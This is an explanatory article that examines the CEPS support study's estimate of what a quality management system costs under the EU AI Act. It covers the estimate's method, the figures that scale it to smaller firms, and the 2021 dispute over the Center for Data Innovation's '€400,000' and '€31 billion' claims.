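# The €193,000–330,000 estimate for a quality management system under the EU AI Act

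## What the figure is and what the proposed law asked of companies

In 2021, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues estimated that a firm of 100 employees with no quality management system (QMS) would have to spend a one-time €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year, to bring one AI product to market under rules the European Commission was then proposing. A QMS is a company's documented procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its products. The rules became the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. The estimate appears in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, wrote for the Commission with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone.

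The researchers assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop, so even the low end of the range is more than the cost of building the product. Most of the yearly sum is the pay of one full-time employee who looks after the QMS. Renda and colleagues described the range in their summary as the cost of "setting up a new QMS", but their calculation also includes the conformity assessment of one product, which checks that it meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. A firm that already had a QMS and only needed to upgrade it would pay €117,750 to €174,800 up front. A firm with several AI products could spread most of the cost across them.

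The figure became disputed when the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the US-based Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, used it to put the cost for a small business at "up to €400,000". The Commission and CEPS objected. Lobbyists were still using versions of the figure in 2026.

### The duty to have a quality management system

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (21 April 2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Uses with unacceptable risk were to be illegal. Almost all the burden on companies fell on high-risk systems. For limited- and minimal-risk systems, companies had little to do beyond some disclosure, such as telling people they were talking to a chatbot.

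A system could count as high-risk if it was a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needed an outside check under EU product law, as some machinery and many medical devices do. It could also count if its use appeared in Annex III, a list covering eight areas that included biometric identification, education, employment, credit and law enforcement. In the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), a staff document that accompanied the proposal, officials guessed that no more than 5% to 15% of all AI applications would be high-risk.

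For example, a firm with 100 employees might sell software for ranking job applicants. The software would be high-risk because Annex III included recruitment. The firm would be the provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The employers who buy the software would be deployers, which the 2021 proposal called "users".

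The proposal treated providers and deployers differently. The text that follows the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* required a deployer to follow the system's instructions, use relevant input data where it controlled that data, keep the logs, and monitor the system's performance. If the system seemed to present a risk, the deployer had to stop using it and tell the provider or distributor. None of these duties involved a QMS, so the estimate doesn't cover an employer of any size that only buys the ranking software. That changes if the employer resells the software under its own name, uses it for a new purpose or substantially modifies it, because Article 28 would then make the employer a provider.

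Providers had a longer list of duties, in Article 16. They had to meet technical requirements on data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. They had to write technical documentation, get the system through a conformity assessment, register it where the law called for registration, attach the CE marking (the sign that a product conforms to EU rules), and correct it if it turned out not to conform. They also had to have a QMS. Article 17 gave the minimum contents under thirteen headings. For the ranking software, the firm would need written policies, procedures and instructions on at least the following:

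- a strategy for complying with the regulation, including how the firm handles changes to the software
- how it designs the software and verifies the design
- how it develops the software and controls quality
- which tests it runs before, during and after development, and how often
- which technical standards it applies, and what it does instead where it does not apply the relevant ones in full
- how it collects, labels, filters, stores and retains data, which here might mean old applications and hiring decisions
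- how it identifies and reduces risks
- how it monitors the software once employers are using it
- how it reports serious incidents and malfunctions
- how it communicates with authorities, notified bodies and customers
- how it keeps records
- how it manages resources, including security of supply
- who among managers and staff answers for each of these

A careful software company already does much of this, and Commission officials repeatedly described the high-risk requirements and duties as mostly common practice among diligent firms. But Renda and colleagues found that much of the expense comes from establishing written, auditable procedures for these practices, which involves preparing administrative documents and adjusting internal processes. Most of that expense is a one-off cost.

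Article 17 also had a proportionality clause. In the final law, as Springlex's *Article 17 Quality management system* reproduces it, providers implement the thirteen points in proportion to the size of their organisation. The clause has no thresholds or numbers, so it is unclear how much less paperwork a firm of 20 people may have than one of 2,000. Banks got more definite relief, because they could satisfy the QMS duty by following the internal governance rules that already applied to them.

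### Internal control and notified bodies

The cost of having a QMS is separate from the cost of having it inspected. The proposal had two routes of conformity assessment, and only one involved an inspector.

Under internal control, the provider had to check its own QMS and product against the law, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking. On the other route, a notified body (an independent organisation officially authorised to carry out conformity assessments for a fee) had to examine the QMS and the product's technical documentation, then return for regular audits. On either route, the provider needed a new assessment after any substantial modification of the system, but not after changes it had planned and documented at the first assessment.

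The ranking software was subject to internal control, which Article 43 of the proposal prescribed for points 2 to 8 of Annex III. Those points cover every area on the list except biometrics. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the final law, has the same rule.

Providers of biometric systems, in point 1, could choose internal control only if they had fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission could issue instead. Harmonised standards are technical standards that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a product that follows them counts as meeting the legal requirements they cover. None existed yet for the AI Act, and officials assumed in 2021 that a large set would be ready in three to four years. Without standards or specifications, a provider of biometric systems would have needed a notified body.

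AI in products such as medical devices or machinery still went through the assessment that existing product law required, which was extended to cover the new AI requirements. For many of these products, a notified body that the manufacturer was already paying carried out the assessment.

The Commission had practical reasons for relying so heavily on self-assessment. Its officials wrote in the Impact Assessment that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate. Renda and colleagues had found that well-equipped and qualified notified bodies were "in extremely short supply". Article 43 would also have let the Commission move the areas in points 2 to 8 to the notified-body route later, without a new law.

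The €193,000 estimate assumes a notified body throughout, so it includes audit and review fees that the ranking firm would not owe, and on this count it is too high for that firm. Under internal control, the firm would still have to pay to set up a QMS, which is the largest single item in the estimate. Article 16 imposed a QMS on every provider of a high-risk system regardless of route, and officials described internal checks as requiring "robust quality and risk management systems".

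The notified body is in the calculation because Renda and colleagues took medical devices as their model. The Medical Device Regulation is the EU law that sets out what manufacturers must show before they may sell a medical device, and one of its procedures has a notified body audit the manufacturer's QMS and review the documentation of each product. ISO 9001 is the international QMS standard for firms in any industry, and ISO 13485 is the corresponding standard for makers of medical devices. The researchers assumed that an AI company would build its QMS to ISO 9001 and the new regulation, and they expected an AI-specific standard to follow in some years. One was in draft by April 2026, when the German technology association VDE described it in *EU AI Act* (2026). According to that account, a company can integrate the new QMS with one it already runs under ISO 13485, but the AI Act's AI-specific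 requirements take additional resources. A medical device company would therefore have much less to build than the ranking firm, but it would still have some costs.

### The support study and the Impact Assessment

Two documents from April 2021 contain cost estimates for the proposed law. People later confused them, which is easy to do because the title of one includes the title of the other.

The €193,000 figure appears in the support study. Thirteen named authors from CEPS, ICF and Wavestone completed the manuscript in April 2021, with Andrea Renda of CEPS as project leader. The Commission's digital department commissioned the study to supply evidence: a survey of the risks of AI, a comparison of other countries' policies, an analysis of responses to a public consultation, and the cost estimates. Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of requirements from a 2020 Commission white paper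 and warned that the final content of the regulation was still uncertain. According to a legal notice at the front, the study "reflects the views only of the authors" and the Commission does not guarantee the accuracy of its data.

The Impact Assessment is the Commission's own staff document, dated 21 April 2021. It examines the case for a law and compares options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI. It also had to pass review by the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments. According to the Explanatory Memorandum, the board gave a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020 and a positive one in March 2021, once officials had substantially revised the text. The Commission's website lists the Impact Assessment separately from the support study, which has its own download page, *Study supporting the impact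 assessment of the AI regulation*.

The confusion has some basis, because officials took the cost estimates in the Impact Assessment from the support study and acknowledged it. But they left out the cost of setting up a QMS. For an average high-risk system with development costs of €170,000, the Impact Assessment includes €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for conformity assessment, a total of €9,000 to €14,500.

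Officials left out the cost of a QMS, reasoning that the companies concerned would already have one. They discussed the QMS only as part of assessment by a notified body. Companies whose products already went through such an assessment had a QMS in place, they wrote, and sellers of remote biometric identification could "equally be presumed" to have one, since no customer would risk its reputation on a system without proper quality control. The remaining costs were the first audit, at €1,000 to €2,000 a day for the auditor, and smaller audits each year after that.

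This is reasonable for a maker of medical devices. For biometrics it is a guess about customers, though perhaps a good one. It does not apply to the ranking firm, which has no notified body and so is not covered by the passage on quality management. Article 17 still requires that firm to have a QMS, and the officials gave no reason to think it would already have one. Legislators later let the smallest companies set up a QMS in simplified form because of the expense, and ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 146 Facilitating the introduction of quality management for microenterprises* describes a QMS as "one of the most costly obligations" in the law.

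The omission also helps to explain why the two documents differ so much in tone on small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The officials concluded that the requirements "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs", although they acknowledged that the added costs might discourage some at the margin. Renda and colleagues, who considered the set-up cost of a QMS, wrote that the upfront expense "could effectively impose an entry barrier to the market", but added that the negative impact of the regulation "should not be overstated".

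## How the estimate was built in 2020

Most of the numbers behind the estimate came from one man, Koen Cobbaert, who works on quality and regulation at Philips. Renda and colleagues interviewed him twice about the cost of conformity assessment under the Medical Device Regulation. He worked through the case of a firm with 100 employees that puts one medical device on the EU market, and the researchers applied his costs to AI. They reasoned that the medical device industry already sells some AI software, needs similar technical expertise, and makes products that can do harm on a similar scale if they are faulty.

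According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the team did the study in late 2020, months before the proposal came out, so Cobbaert had no published Article 17 to work from. He priced the quality management system of a medical device company.

### The interviews and the workshop

Cobbaert has over 15 years of experience with medical device software, including submissions to regulators around the world, according to internetforum.eu's *Speaker profile*. He also represents industry at the Commission through two trade associations, COCIR and DITTA. That role gives him some interest in high cost estimates, which is a reason to compare his numbers with other sources where any exist.

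The researchers presented Cobbaert's estimates at a workshop on 7 October, to which they had invited accreditation bodies and standards organisations. Eleven people filled in a short survey, and six of them considered his estimates the most realistic. Several pointed out that the estimates included the cost of setting up new systems and that a firm would pay less afterwards. Renda and colleagues described this as general agreement but did not report what the other five respondents thought.

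This is thin evidence, because the workshop could have caught a gross error but did not produce a second estimate. The researchers had several comparisons for the cost of examining a single product, including French and Dutch security certificates and the assessment of laptops and lifts, but they offered none for the cost of setting up a QMS. They also recorded that stakeholders and notified bodies regarded the study's estimates as "notional".

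### The calculation

Besides the QMS, the estimate includes an information security management system (ISMS), meaning a company's documented procedures for protecting its data and computer systems. The full calculation for a firm with 100 employees and one AI product is as follows, with staff time at €32 an hour:

| One-off cost | Firm without a QMS (€) | Firm upgrading a QMS (€) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
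| Setting up or upgrading the QMS | 80,100–160,100 | 5,380 | New QMS: Cobbaert's range plus €100 to buy a standard. Upgrade: equal to 165 hours of staff time plus €100 |
| Training | 1,600 | 1,070 | 30 minutes per employee for a new QMS, 20 for an upgrade |
| Audit of the QMS | 32,550–65,100 | 32,550–65,100 | €1,550 a day |
| Setting up the ISMS | 30,000 | 30,000 | Lump sum, including labour |
| Audit of the ISMS | 32,550 | 32,550 | Lump sum |
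| QMS documentation | 3,200 | 3,200 | 100 hours of staff time |
| Product documentation | 10,000–30,000 | 10,000–30,000 | Depends on the product and the organisation |
| Notified body's review of the product documentation | 3,000–7,500 | 3,000–7,500 | 1 to 2.5 days at €400 an hour |
| **Total** | **193,000–330,050** | **117,750–174,800** | |

The two column headings in the published table are swapped. "Company using QMS" appears above the higher numbers, as if having a QMS made compliance more expensive. But Renda and colleagues wrote in the surrounding text that a company with a QMS does not pay the set-up cost, and their next table lists the higher numbers under firms without a QMS.

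Setting up the quality management system accounts for 42% of the low total and 49% of the high one. About a third of the total goes to outside auditors and the notified body. The information security management system and its audit together cost €62,550, which is 32% of the low total and 19% of the high one.

The thirteen headings of Article 17 in the proposed law did not include an ISMS. Renda and colleagues added one because they expected it to become best practice for complying with the AI rules, as it was for medical devices. They noted that it would probably cost less if the product processed no personal data. That lower cost would not apply to the firm with the ranking software, because its product processes job applications, which contain personal data.

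Only the costs in the last two lines recur with each new product, so a second product of the same kind would add €13,000 to €37,500. A firm with three products would pay €219,000 to €405,050 in all, or about €73,000 to €135,000 per product.

A firm that already has a QMS saves €75,250 to €155,250, nearly all of it on the first line. It still pays for a full audit, because the researchers expected AI to be unfamiliar to notified bodies as well as producers. It also pays for a new ISMS. But if an ISMS was already best practice among medical device companies, many firms with a QMS would have had one. The ISMS lines make up 36% to 53% of the upgrade total, so that total is probably too high for firms that already had both systems.

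### The yearly cost

The estimate of €71,400 a year includes €9,000 for a yearly audit, in which two auditors each spend two days at the firm and charge €300 an hour. The other €62,400 is the pay of one full-time employee who maintains the QMS and keeps the documentation up to date, working 260 days of 7.5 hours at €32 an hour.

Renda and colleagues were inconsistent about who pays the €62,400. They wrote in the text that for companies with an existing QMS, this cost is "indistinguishable from BAU and best practice", where BAU (business as usual) means spending that a company would make even without the new law. But their table includes the €62,400 for companies with and without a QMS. The text is more convincing, because a company that runs a QMS already has someone in charge of it. If the text is right, such a company's new yearly cost is €9,000.

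Adding one year's costs to the one-off costs gives €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm without a QMS. The researchers gave both sums in a passage about smaller enterprises and attributed them to Cobbaert. The higher sum roughly matches the "up to €400,000" that CDI later used.

### Smaller firms

Cobbaert's example had 100 employees, and most AI start-ups are smaller. To estimate their costs, Renda and colleagues divided each item into a fixed part, which every firm pays, and a variable part, which depends on the number of staff:

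total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (staff ÷ 100)

They assumed that half of the set-up and initial audit costs were fixed. The yearly costs were entirely fixed and training was entirely variable. This makes the fixed costs €167,100 to €235,625 and the variable costs €97,300 to €165,825. A firm of 50 pays all of the fixed costs and half of the variable costs:

- low estimate: 167,100 + 48,650 = €215,750
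- high estimate: 235,625 + 82,913 = €318,538

The researchers rounded these figures to €216,000 and €319,000, and industry groups later used the higher one. Both include the first year's €71,400, so the one-off part is about €144,000 to €247,000.

For a 50-person firm that only upgrades its QMS, the study's estimate is €159,000 to €202,000. This again includes the €62,400 that such a firm would spend anyway. Without it, the range is about €97,000 to €140,000.

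The researchers had no data for the half-and-half split. They also wrote that documentation costs were roughly proportionate to the size of the firm or the complexity of its system, but in their table half of these costs are fixed. For a firm of 50 people, the difference is only €3,300 to €8,300.

The formula matters more for very small firms. A firm with ten employees would pay about €177,000 to €252,000 in the first year, almost two thirds of what a firm with 100 would pay. Both firms would need a full-time employee for the QMS.

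Certifiers' rules on audit length provide a partial check of the formula. Under the International Accreditation Forum's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023), an initial QMS audit starts from seven days for a firm of 86 to 125 people, five days for 46 to 65, and two days for six to ten. A firm of 50 would therefore need about 71% of the audit time of a firm of 100, close to the formula's 75%. A firm of ten would need about 29%, but the formula gives 55%. For audits, then, the formula works reasonably well at 50 employees but gives too high a figure at ten.

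### Wages, audits and documentation

Most of the experts at the workshop considered €32 an hour, Eurostat's average for the information and communication sector, too low for AI specialists. Renda and colleagues replied in a footnote that the critics worked in more advanced economies and that an EU average was a reasonable reference point.

The wage has little effect on the headline range. For a firm without a QMS, only training and QMS documentation depend on it, so doubling it to €64 would add €4,800 to the one-off total. The larger items are lump sums that already include whatever wages Cobbaert assumed. The yearly cost would rise much more, by €62,400. With both increases, the first year would cost €331,600 to €468,650.

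The estimate seems to allow too much time for the QMS audit. At €1,550 a day, the €32,550 to €65,100 budgeted pays for 21 to 42 days. Certifiers normally start from seven days and add time for high-risk or heavily regulated work, and medical devices have their own, longer schedule. RAPS's *Setting up a Quality Management System*, a chapter from a professional society for regulatory specialists, lists ten days for a medical device firm of 86 to 125 people. That is the closest comparison for Cobbaert's example, and it is less than half the low estimate of 21 days.

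The yearly audit in the same calculation also points to a shorter initial audit. Under the International Accreditation Forum's rules, a year's follow-up audits should take about a third as long as the initial audit. The estimate includes four auditor-days a year, which would fit an initial audit of about 12 days. A ten-day initial audit at €1,550 a day would cost €15,500 and lower the total to between €175,950 and €280,450.

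Current assessment prices, however, are higher than those in the estimate. BSI, a British certification company that was still working towards designation as a notified body for AI, lists its prices for AI Act assessments in *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025). A QMS audit costs €2,390 a day, about 50% more than in the 2020 estimate. Reviewing a product's documentation, datasets and models costs €4,356 a day with a three-day minimum, or at least €13,068. The estimate put this review at €3,000 to €7,500.

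BSI would charge about €39,200 for a ten-day QMS audit, the minimum review and the €6,535 application fee, with the 10% discount for medium-sized companies. The corresponding lines in the estimate total €35,550 to €72,600. The researchers seem to have assumed too many days and too low a price per day, but these errors partly cancel out. The range is therefore plausible, though BSI's figure is near the low end. An AI audit could take longer than ten days.

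The figure for product documentation may count some costs twice. When Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of examining a single product, a medical device industry expert told them that the technical documentation might cost a smaller firm €10,000 to €30,000, including internal testing. They had already counted testing among the costs of meeting the law's technical requirements, so they used only €4,800 for the documentation. In the QMS calculation, however, they used the full €10,000 to €30,000.

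The QMS estimate does not include the cost of the technical requirements, which the study estimates at €29,277 for an average AI product before subtracting business-as-usual costs. Adding the two is reasonable for a firm that starts from nothing, but testing may then be counted twice. If product documentation were counted at €4,800, the QMS estimate would be €5,200 to €25,200 lower.

### Costs left out

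The researchers excluded the cost of outside legal advice, although companies said they would need it for all compliance activities. Fees ranged from €250 to €1,600 an hour, and nobody could tell how many hours a product would take. At those rates, 100 hours would cost €25,000 to €160,000. The estimate does include some outside help, because the upper end of the QMS set-up cost allows for consultants.

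They also did not estimate the cost of delay. A company that has to wait for certification before it can sell its product loses revenue, and for a start-up with little cash this could be worse than the fees. They mentioned, but did not calculate, the cost of staff time spent answering a notified body's criticisms and the extra cost of development at several sites. They also expected notified bodies to charge more in the early years, when many applicants would compete for few assessors.

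### A firm under internal control

For the ranking firm, the largest correction is downward, because it assesses itself and has no notified body to pay. Renda and colleagues did not estimate this case. A rough version comes from taking their total and subtracting the QMS audit, the notified body's review and both ISMS lines:

- low estimate: 193,000 − 32,550 − 3,000 − 62,550 = €94,900
- high estimate: 330,050 − 65,100 − 7,500 − 62,550 = €194,900

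What remains is the QMS itself, training and documentation. The yearly cost falls only to €62,400, since the employee stays and the audit goes.

Subtracting the whole ISMS understates the law's cost to a firm with weak security, which would have to spend something to meet the proposal's security requirements for high-risk systems. If the firm sets up an ISMS but does not have it audited, the range is €124,900 to €224,900. Neither range includes the staff time for carrying out the self-assessment. Both are still well below the published range and consist mostly of Cobbaert's estimate for setting up a QMS.

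### The EU-wide totals

Renda and colleagues left the QMS estimate out of their totals for the European economy. They assumed instead that every high-risk product would go through EU-type examination, in which a notified body examines and tests a single product. They estimated that an examination would cost €16,800 for a product that already needed a conformity assessment under other laws and €23,000 for any other product. Together with the cost of the technical requirements, this came to about €1.5 billion for the EU in 2025.

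They made this choice because they did not know how many companies would use each procedure, but the choice fits poorly with their other findings. They had concluded that type examination of software "does not seem feasible" with the skills and testing methods then available. At the workshop, five of the 11 respondents thought companies would prefer the QMS procedure, and none thought companies would prefer type examination.

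The effect on the total could be large. If 1,000 firms each paid the low estimate of €193,000, they would spend €193 million, compared with €727 million for all conformity assessments in the 2025 total. The researchers also list the QMS separately in their conclusion, as an upfront cost of "up to EUR 330,000 per firm". That wording omits the lower end of the range and the 100 employees.

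## The dispute of 2021 between the Center for Data Innovation, the Commission and CEPS

The European Commission's Impact Assessment of April 2021 put the cost of compliance for an average high-risk system at €9,000 to €14,500, far below the figure Renda and colleagues had calculated for a firm without a QMS. Three months later, the Center for Data Innovation (CDI) put the cost for a small business at up to €400,000. Both the Commission and CDI took their numbers from the support study.

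### How the Commission reached its figure

The officials started from the study's €29,277 for the technical requirements. They excluded €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, because a company has to make its product work with or without a law, and €7,764 for human oversight, because deployers bear that cost. That left €10,780 for data, documentation and information for users. They assumed that companies would do about a third of this work anyway, which reduced the figure to €6,000 to €7,000. The rest of the total, €3,000 to €7,500, is a notified body's fee for reviewing the product's documentation.

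This calculation excludes the cost of setting up a QMS because the officials presumed that firms assessed by a notified body already had one. They gave no such reason for firms that assess themselves, like the one with the ranking software.

The omission makes a large difference to the passage on small firms. The officials compared the €6,000 to €7,000 with the average SME's yearly value added, which they put at €174,000, and the law would take about 4% of that. Under the support study's scaling formula, a ten-person firm without a QMS would pay at least €177,000 in its first year, more than the average SME's entire value added.

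The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had pressed the officials about costs twice before they published, and the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains both verdicts. The board rejected the first draft after a meeting on 16 December 2020, citing three shortcomings. One was that the officials had not made clear how large the costs would be for the kinds of AI they wanted to regulate. The board could not tell whether fixed costs "could create prohibitive barriers for SMEs".

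The officials resubmitted the draft on 23 February 2021. The board approved it in March but still had one criticism, again about costs. It said the draft did not justify its cost levels or give their sources, and asked the officials to explain in detail where and why their costs differed from the support study's. The board did not single out the QMS, but the cost table attached to its opinion, which comes from the officials' draft, has an entry for auditing a QMS and none for setting one up.

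The published Impact Assessment meets this request only in part. The officials named the support study as their source and explained what they had subtracted for business-as-usual costs. But their passages on verification and SMEs left out the study's cost estimate of €193,000 to €330,050 for a firm without a QMS. They could have printed the figure and argued that few firms would face it, but a critic of the law brought it to the press instead.

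### CDI's €400,000

CDI released *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* on 25 July 2021. In it, Benjamin Mueller, a senior policy analyst at the think tank, put the total cost of compliance for a small business at "up to €400,000" for each high-risk product that needed a QMS.

The number is rounded from €401,450, the top of the first-year cost range that Renda and colleagues gave in the support study for a firm of 100 employees with no QMS. Mueller wrote "up to", so he did not present it as an average.

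CDI's report applied its maximum to the wrong size of firm. According to Tech Monitor, a technology news site, the small business in the report had up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. The study's upper estimate for a firm of 50 is €319,000, so CDI's maximum is about €81,000 too high for a firm of that size, and the gap is larger for smaller firms.

In one respect the figure is too low, because Mueller called it a total and it leaves out the cost of the technical requirements.

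The press release went further. There Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, wrote that the cost would consume about 40% of the profits of a small business with a turnover of €10 million. The percentage implies a profit of €1 million, or 10% of turnover. With the same profit, the estimates for other firms give quite different shares. The provider rows below use the study's first-year costs, and the deployer row uses the Impact Assessment's yearly cost of human oversight for one system:

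| Firm | Cost in the first year (€) | Share of a €1 million profit |
|---|---|---|
| Provider with 100 employees and no QMS | 264,400–401,450 | 26–40% |
| Provider with 50 employees and no QMS | 216,000–319,000 | 22–32% |
| Provider with 50 employees, upgrading a QMS | 159,000–202,000 | 16–20% |
| Deployer | 5,000–8,000 | Less than 1% |

Even 22% of a year's profit is a heavy cost for a small company, though most of it is a one-off. From the second year, a provider without a previous QMS would pay €71,400 a year, or about 7% of the same profit. The press release did not separate one-off from recurring costs.

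The last row of the table points to a more serious problem. The press release described the firm that would pay up to €400,000 as a "typical small or mid-sized enterprise that deploys" a high-risk system. The report's opening pages, also published by the Center's parent organisation, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), assigned the duty to build a QMS to "operators" and the costs to "developers and deployers". But an employer who bought the ranking software would not have had to build a QMS.

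Most readers would not take "deploys" to include a firm that builds a system and then uses it, though a loose reading could. Most companies do not build their own AI and mostly buy applications from outside suppliers, as the Commission's Impact Assessment noted. CDI's figure was therefore too high by a factor of 50 or more for the typical small business.

### The €31 billion

Mueller's estimate that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years made the headlines, rather than the €400,000 figure. ITIF's *Europe's Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021), an extract from a press story, leads with the €31 billion figure. People often cite the two numbers together, but they come from different calculations, and either could be wrong without affecting the other.

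The larger number starts from the €29,277 for the technical requirements, about 17% of the €170,000 that an average system costs to develop. In the higher of the Impact Assessment's two market forecasts, AI investment in the EU grows from €15.5 billion in 2021 to €66.3 billion in 2025, a total of €182 billion over the five years. Seventeen percent of that is €30.9 billion. The same method gives €11.3 billion for 2025 alone, a little more than the €10.9 billion in CDI's press release, so Mueller may have used slightly different yearly figures. With the lower forecast, the five-year sum would have been €13.4 billion.

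In its reply of September 2021, CEPS reconstructed the calculation in much the same way and made two objections. First, Mueller had applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the main duties applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. Second, the 17% was the cost for a company that did none of the required work already. Most companies, for example, already test whether their systems are accurate, so this would not be an added cost for them.

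Both objections are correct, and accounting for them removes most of the €31 billion. With 10% coverage and business-as-usual costs subtracted, the study's upper estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessment. CEPS could have admitted that its own study made the error easy to make. Renda and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that compliance would cost "roughly 17% of total AI investment cost", and limited this to high-risk systems only in the next sentence.

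Mueller defended his estimate by arguing that sectors with high-risk uses made up about 35% of the European economy. This does not support the estimate, because 35% of €31 billion is about €11 billion. CEPS also pointed out that the proposal listed particular applications, not whole sectors. In education, it covered systems that decide on admission or assess students, but not a school's other software.

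His criticism that the 10% was arbitrary was better supported. Renda and colleagues had themselves written that the real share was unknown and would depend on the legal definition. In 2021 that definition covered logic-based and statistical software as well as machine learning. CDI later gave examples of what it could include, such as a recruitment website with a simple rule that warned applicants if they lacked a required licence. If software like that counted, the share could have been well above 10%, though nobody in the dispute produced a better estimate.

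On business-as-usual costs, Mueller told Tech Monitor that the law was unnecessary if companies already did this work. A Commission official answered that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on the goodwill of companies. Mueller's reply does not affect the cost calculation, since a company that already does the work has little more to pay, and the law is meant for companies that don't do it.

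If Mueller calculated the €31 billion as CEPS believed, it also includes nothing for quality management, because the 17% covers only data, record-keeping, information, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. In a press extract, ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, he said that his figure took the cost of a QMS into account, which is true of the €400,000.

### The Commission's answer

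Some of the first responses questioned CDI's motives. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with 'warnings'* (2021) listed members of ITIF's board who worked in public policy for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook, and dismissed the report as "fuzzy, cherry-picked math". The board's membership is a good reason to check CDI's numbers, but the article did not identify an error in them.

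A day later, on 28 July, a Commission official said in Tech Monitor that CDI had confused the Impact Assessment with the support study. This was right, and it matters because someone who looked for the €400,000 in the Impact Assessment would find costs of at most €14,500. According to the article, the official also said that the Commission had requested the study from the European Investment Bank, which was not quite accurate, because CEPS, ICF and Wavestone wrote it.

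The official then said that the expert behind the estimate had described a company of 100 employees, not one of up to 50. The official also said that the €400,000 figure came from the medical device sector and was the maximum for a company that had to introduce a QMS from scratch. All three statements match the study.

The last part of the answer is weaker. The official called such a company a "truly exceptional case" because most of the firms concerned were already subject to product safety law and had a QMS, and so would have no additional costs. But the study's estimate for a 100-person firm that only upgraded its QMS starts at €117,750. That is probably too high for many firms, but the true cost is not zero. The Impact Assessment had also expected these firms to adapt their QMS to the new rules and pay a notified body to audit it.

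Mueller stood by his number and quoted the study's range of €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year, which he still attributed to the Commission's impact assessment. He did not answer the point about 100 employees. His better argument was that if existing companies already had a QMS, the cost would fall mainly on new ones, and the law would protect incumbents. He added that if the Commission really believed companies would have no QMS costs, it should offer to reimburse them.

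The study supports the argument about incumbents. Renda and colleagues expected the one-off cost to deter new entrants more than existing companies, which have already made their investment. So the official and Mueller could both be right, since few existing firms might have to pay the full sum and those few could include most of the start-ups. But this is a much narrower claim than the one in CDI's press release about a typical small business.

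The Commission's spokesperson did not dispute that newcomers would need help and pointed to the Coordinated Plan on AI, a programme of support measures that the Commission had adopted with the proposal. Officials had already conceded in the Impact Assessment that support measures would reduce the costs to SMEs without fully offsetting them.

### Haataja and Bryson, and the reply from CEPS

The first academic analysis, *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* by Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School and Meeri Haataja, appeared on 27 August. It looked at costs to individual organisations and left the effect on the whole economy for later. Haataja and Bryson insisted that the Impact Assessment and the support study were separate sources. The Commission had relied on the study, they wrote, but had chosen to read some of its figures differently and to exclude some categories of cost. They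 counted this among several things that CDI had apparently missed.

Their observation also counts against the Commission. Most of their paper explained and criticised the Commission's analysis, and it ended by listing topics the Commission should say more about. The Scrutiny Board had asked for much the same in March. CDI was wrong to attribute the €400,000 to the Impact Assessment, but Commission officials had made the confusion more likely by using the study's other costs but not this one.

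CEPS replied on 24 September, saying it had "no choice" but to respond to a careless use of its work. Besides objecting to the €31 billion figure, it addressed the €400,000. It said that a company would pay the full cost only if it had no QMS, that the company's costs would fall once the QMS was in place, including for new products, and that only providers of high-risk systems had to have one.

All three are sound, and the last also refutes CDI's phrase about firms that deploy AI. CEPS also acknowledged that these were "relevant costs, especially for SMEs", which is closer to the study than the Commission official's "truly exceptional case".

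But CEPS got its own figures wrong. It wrote that the original numbers were "actually different" from the €400,000, and guessed in a footnote that CDI had added €330,000 and €71,400. Renda and colleagues had done that addition themselves, so CDI could have copied the sum.

CEPS's correction also described the whole €193,000 to €330,000 as the cost of setting up an entirely new QMS. In the study's calculation, set-up accounts for less than half of that amount.

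The reply also does not mention the size of the firm. CEPS said under a separate heading that CDI's cost estimates for SMEs were too high, but the numbers it gave there add up to just over €400,000. CEPS did not use the study's estimate of €319,000 for a firm of 50 people, which would have proved the point.

### Which firms already had a QMS

Much of the dispute depends on how many providers would have had to build a QMS from nothing, and nobody had counted them. Commission staff gave the most confident answer, in the press extract in which Mueller defended his figure. They said that most companies making AI systems already had a QMS and that including the cost would be "misleading". This goes well beyond the Impact Assessment, where officials had presumed this only of firms that a notified body would assess.

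In the support study, however, Renda and colleagues wrote that SMEs were less likely to have a QMS and would therefore face high one-off costs. They expected the same of many firms in lightly regulated industries. Even among medical device companies, where a QMS is normal, they found that many software-only firms were having to certify one for the first time under the new Medical Device Regulation. Makers of recruitment software are therefore unlikely to have certified one any earlier.

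Renda and colleagues assumed in the study that 70% of AI products would fall under existing laws that required a conformity assessment, which gives the Commission some support. However, a conformity assessment does not always involve a QMS. A toy maker, for example, can have a notified body examine a single product. The assumption also concerns products such as machinery and toys, so it provides little evidence about software for recruitment, credit or education. Most small providers in those fields probably had no QMS.

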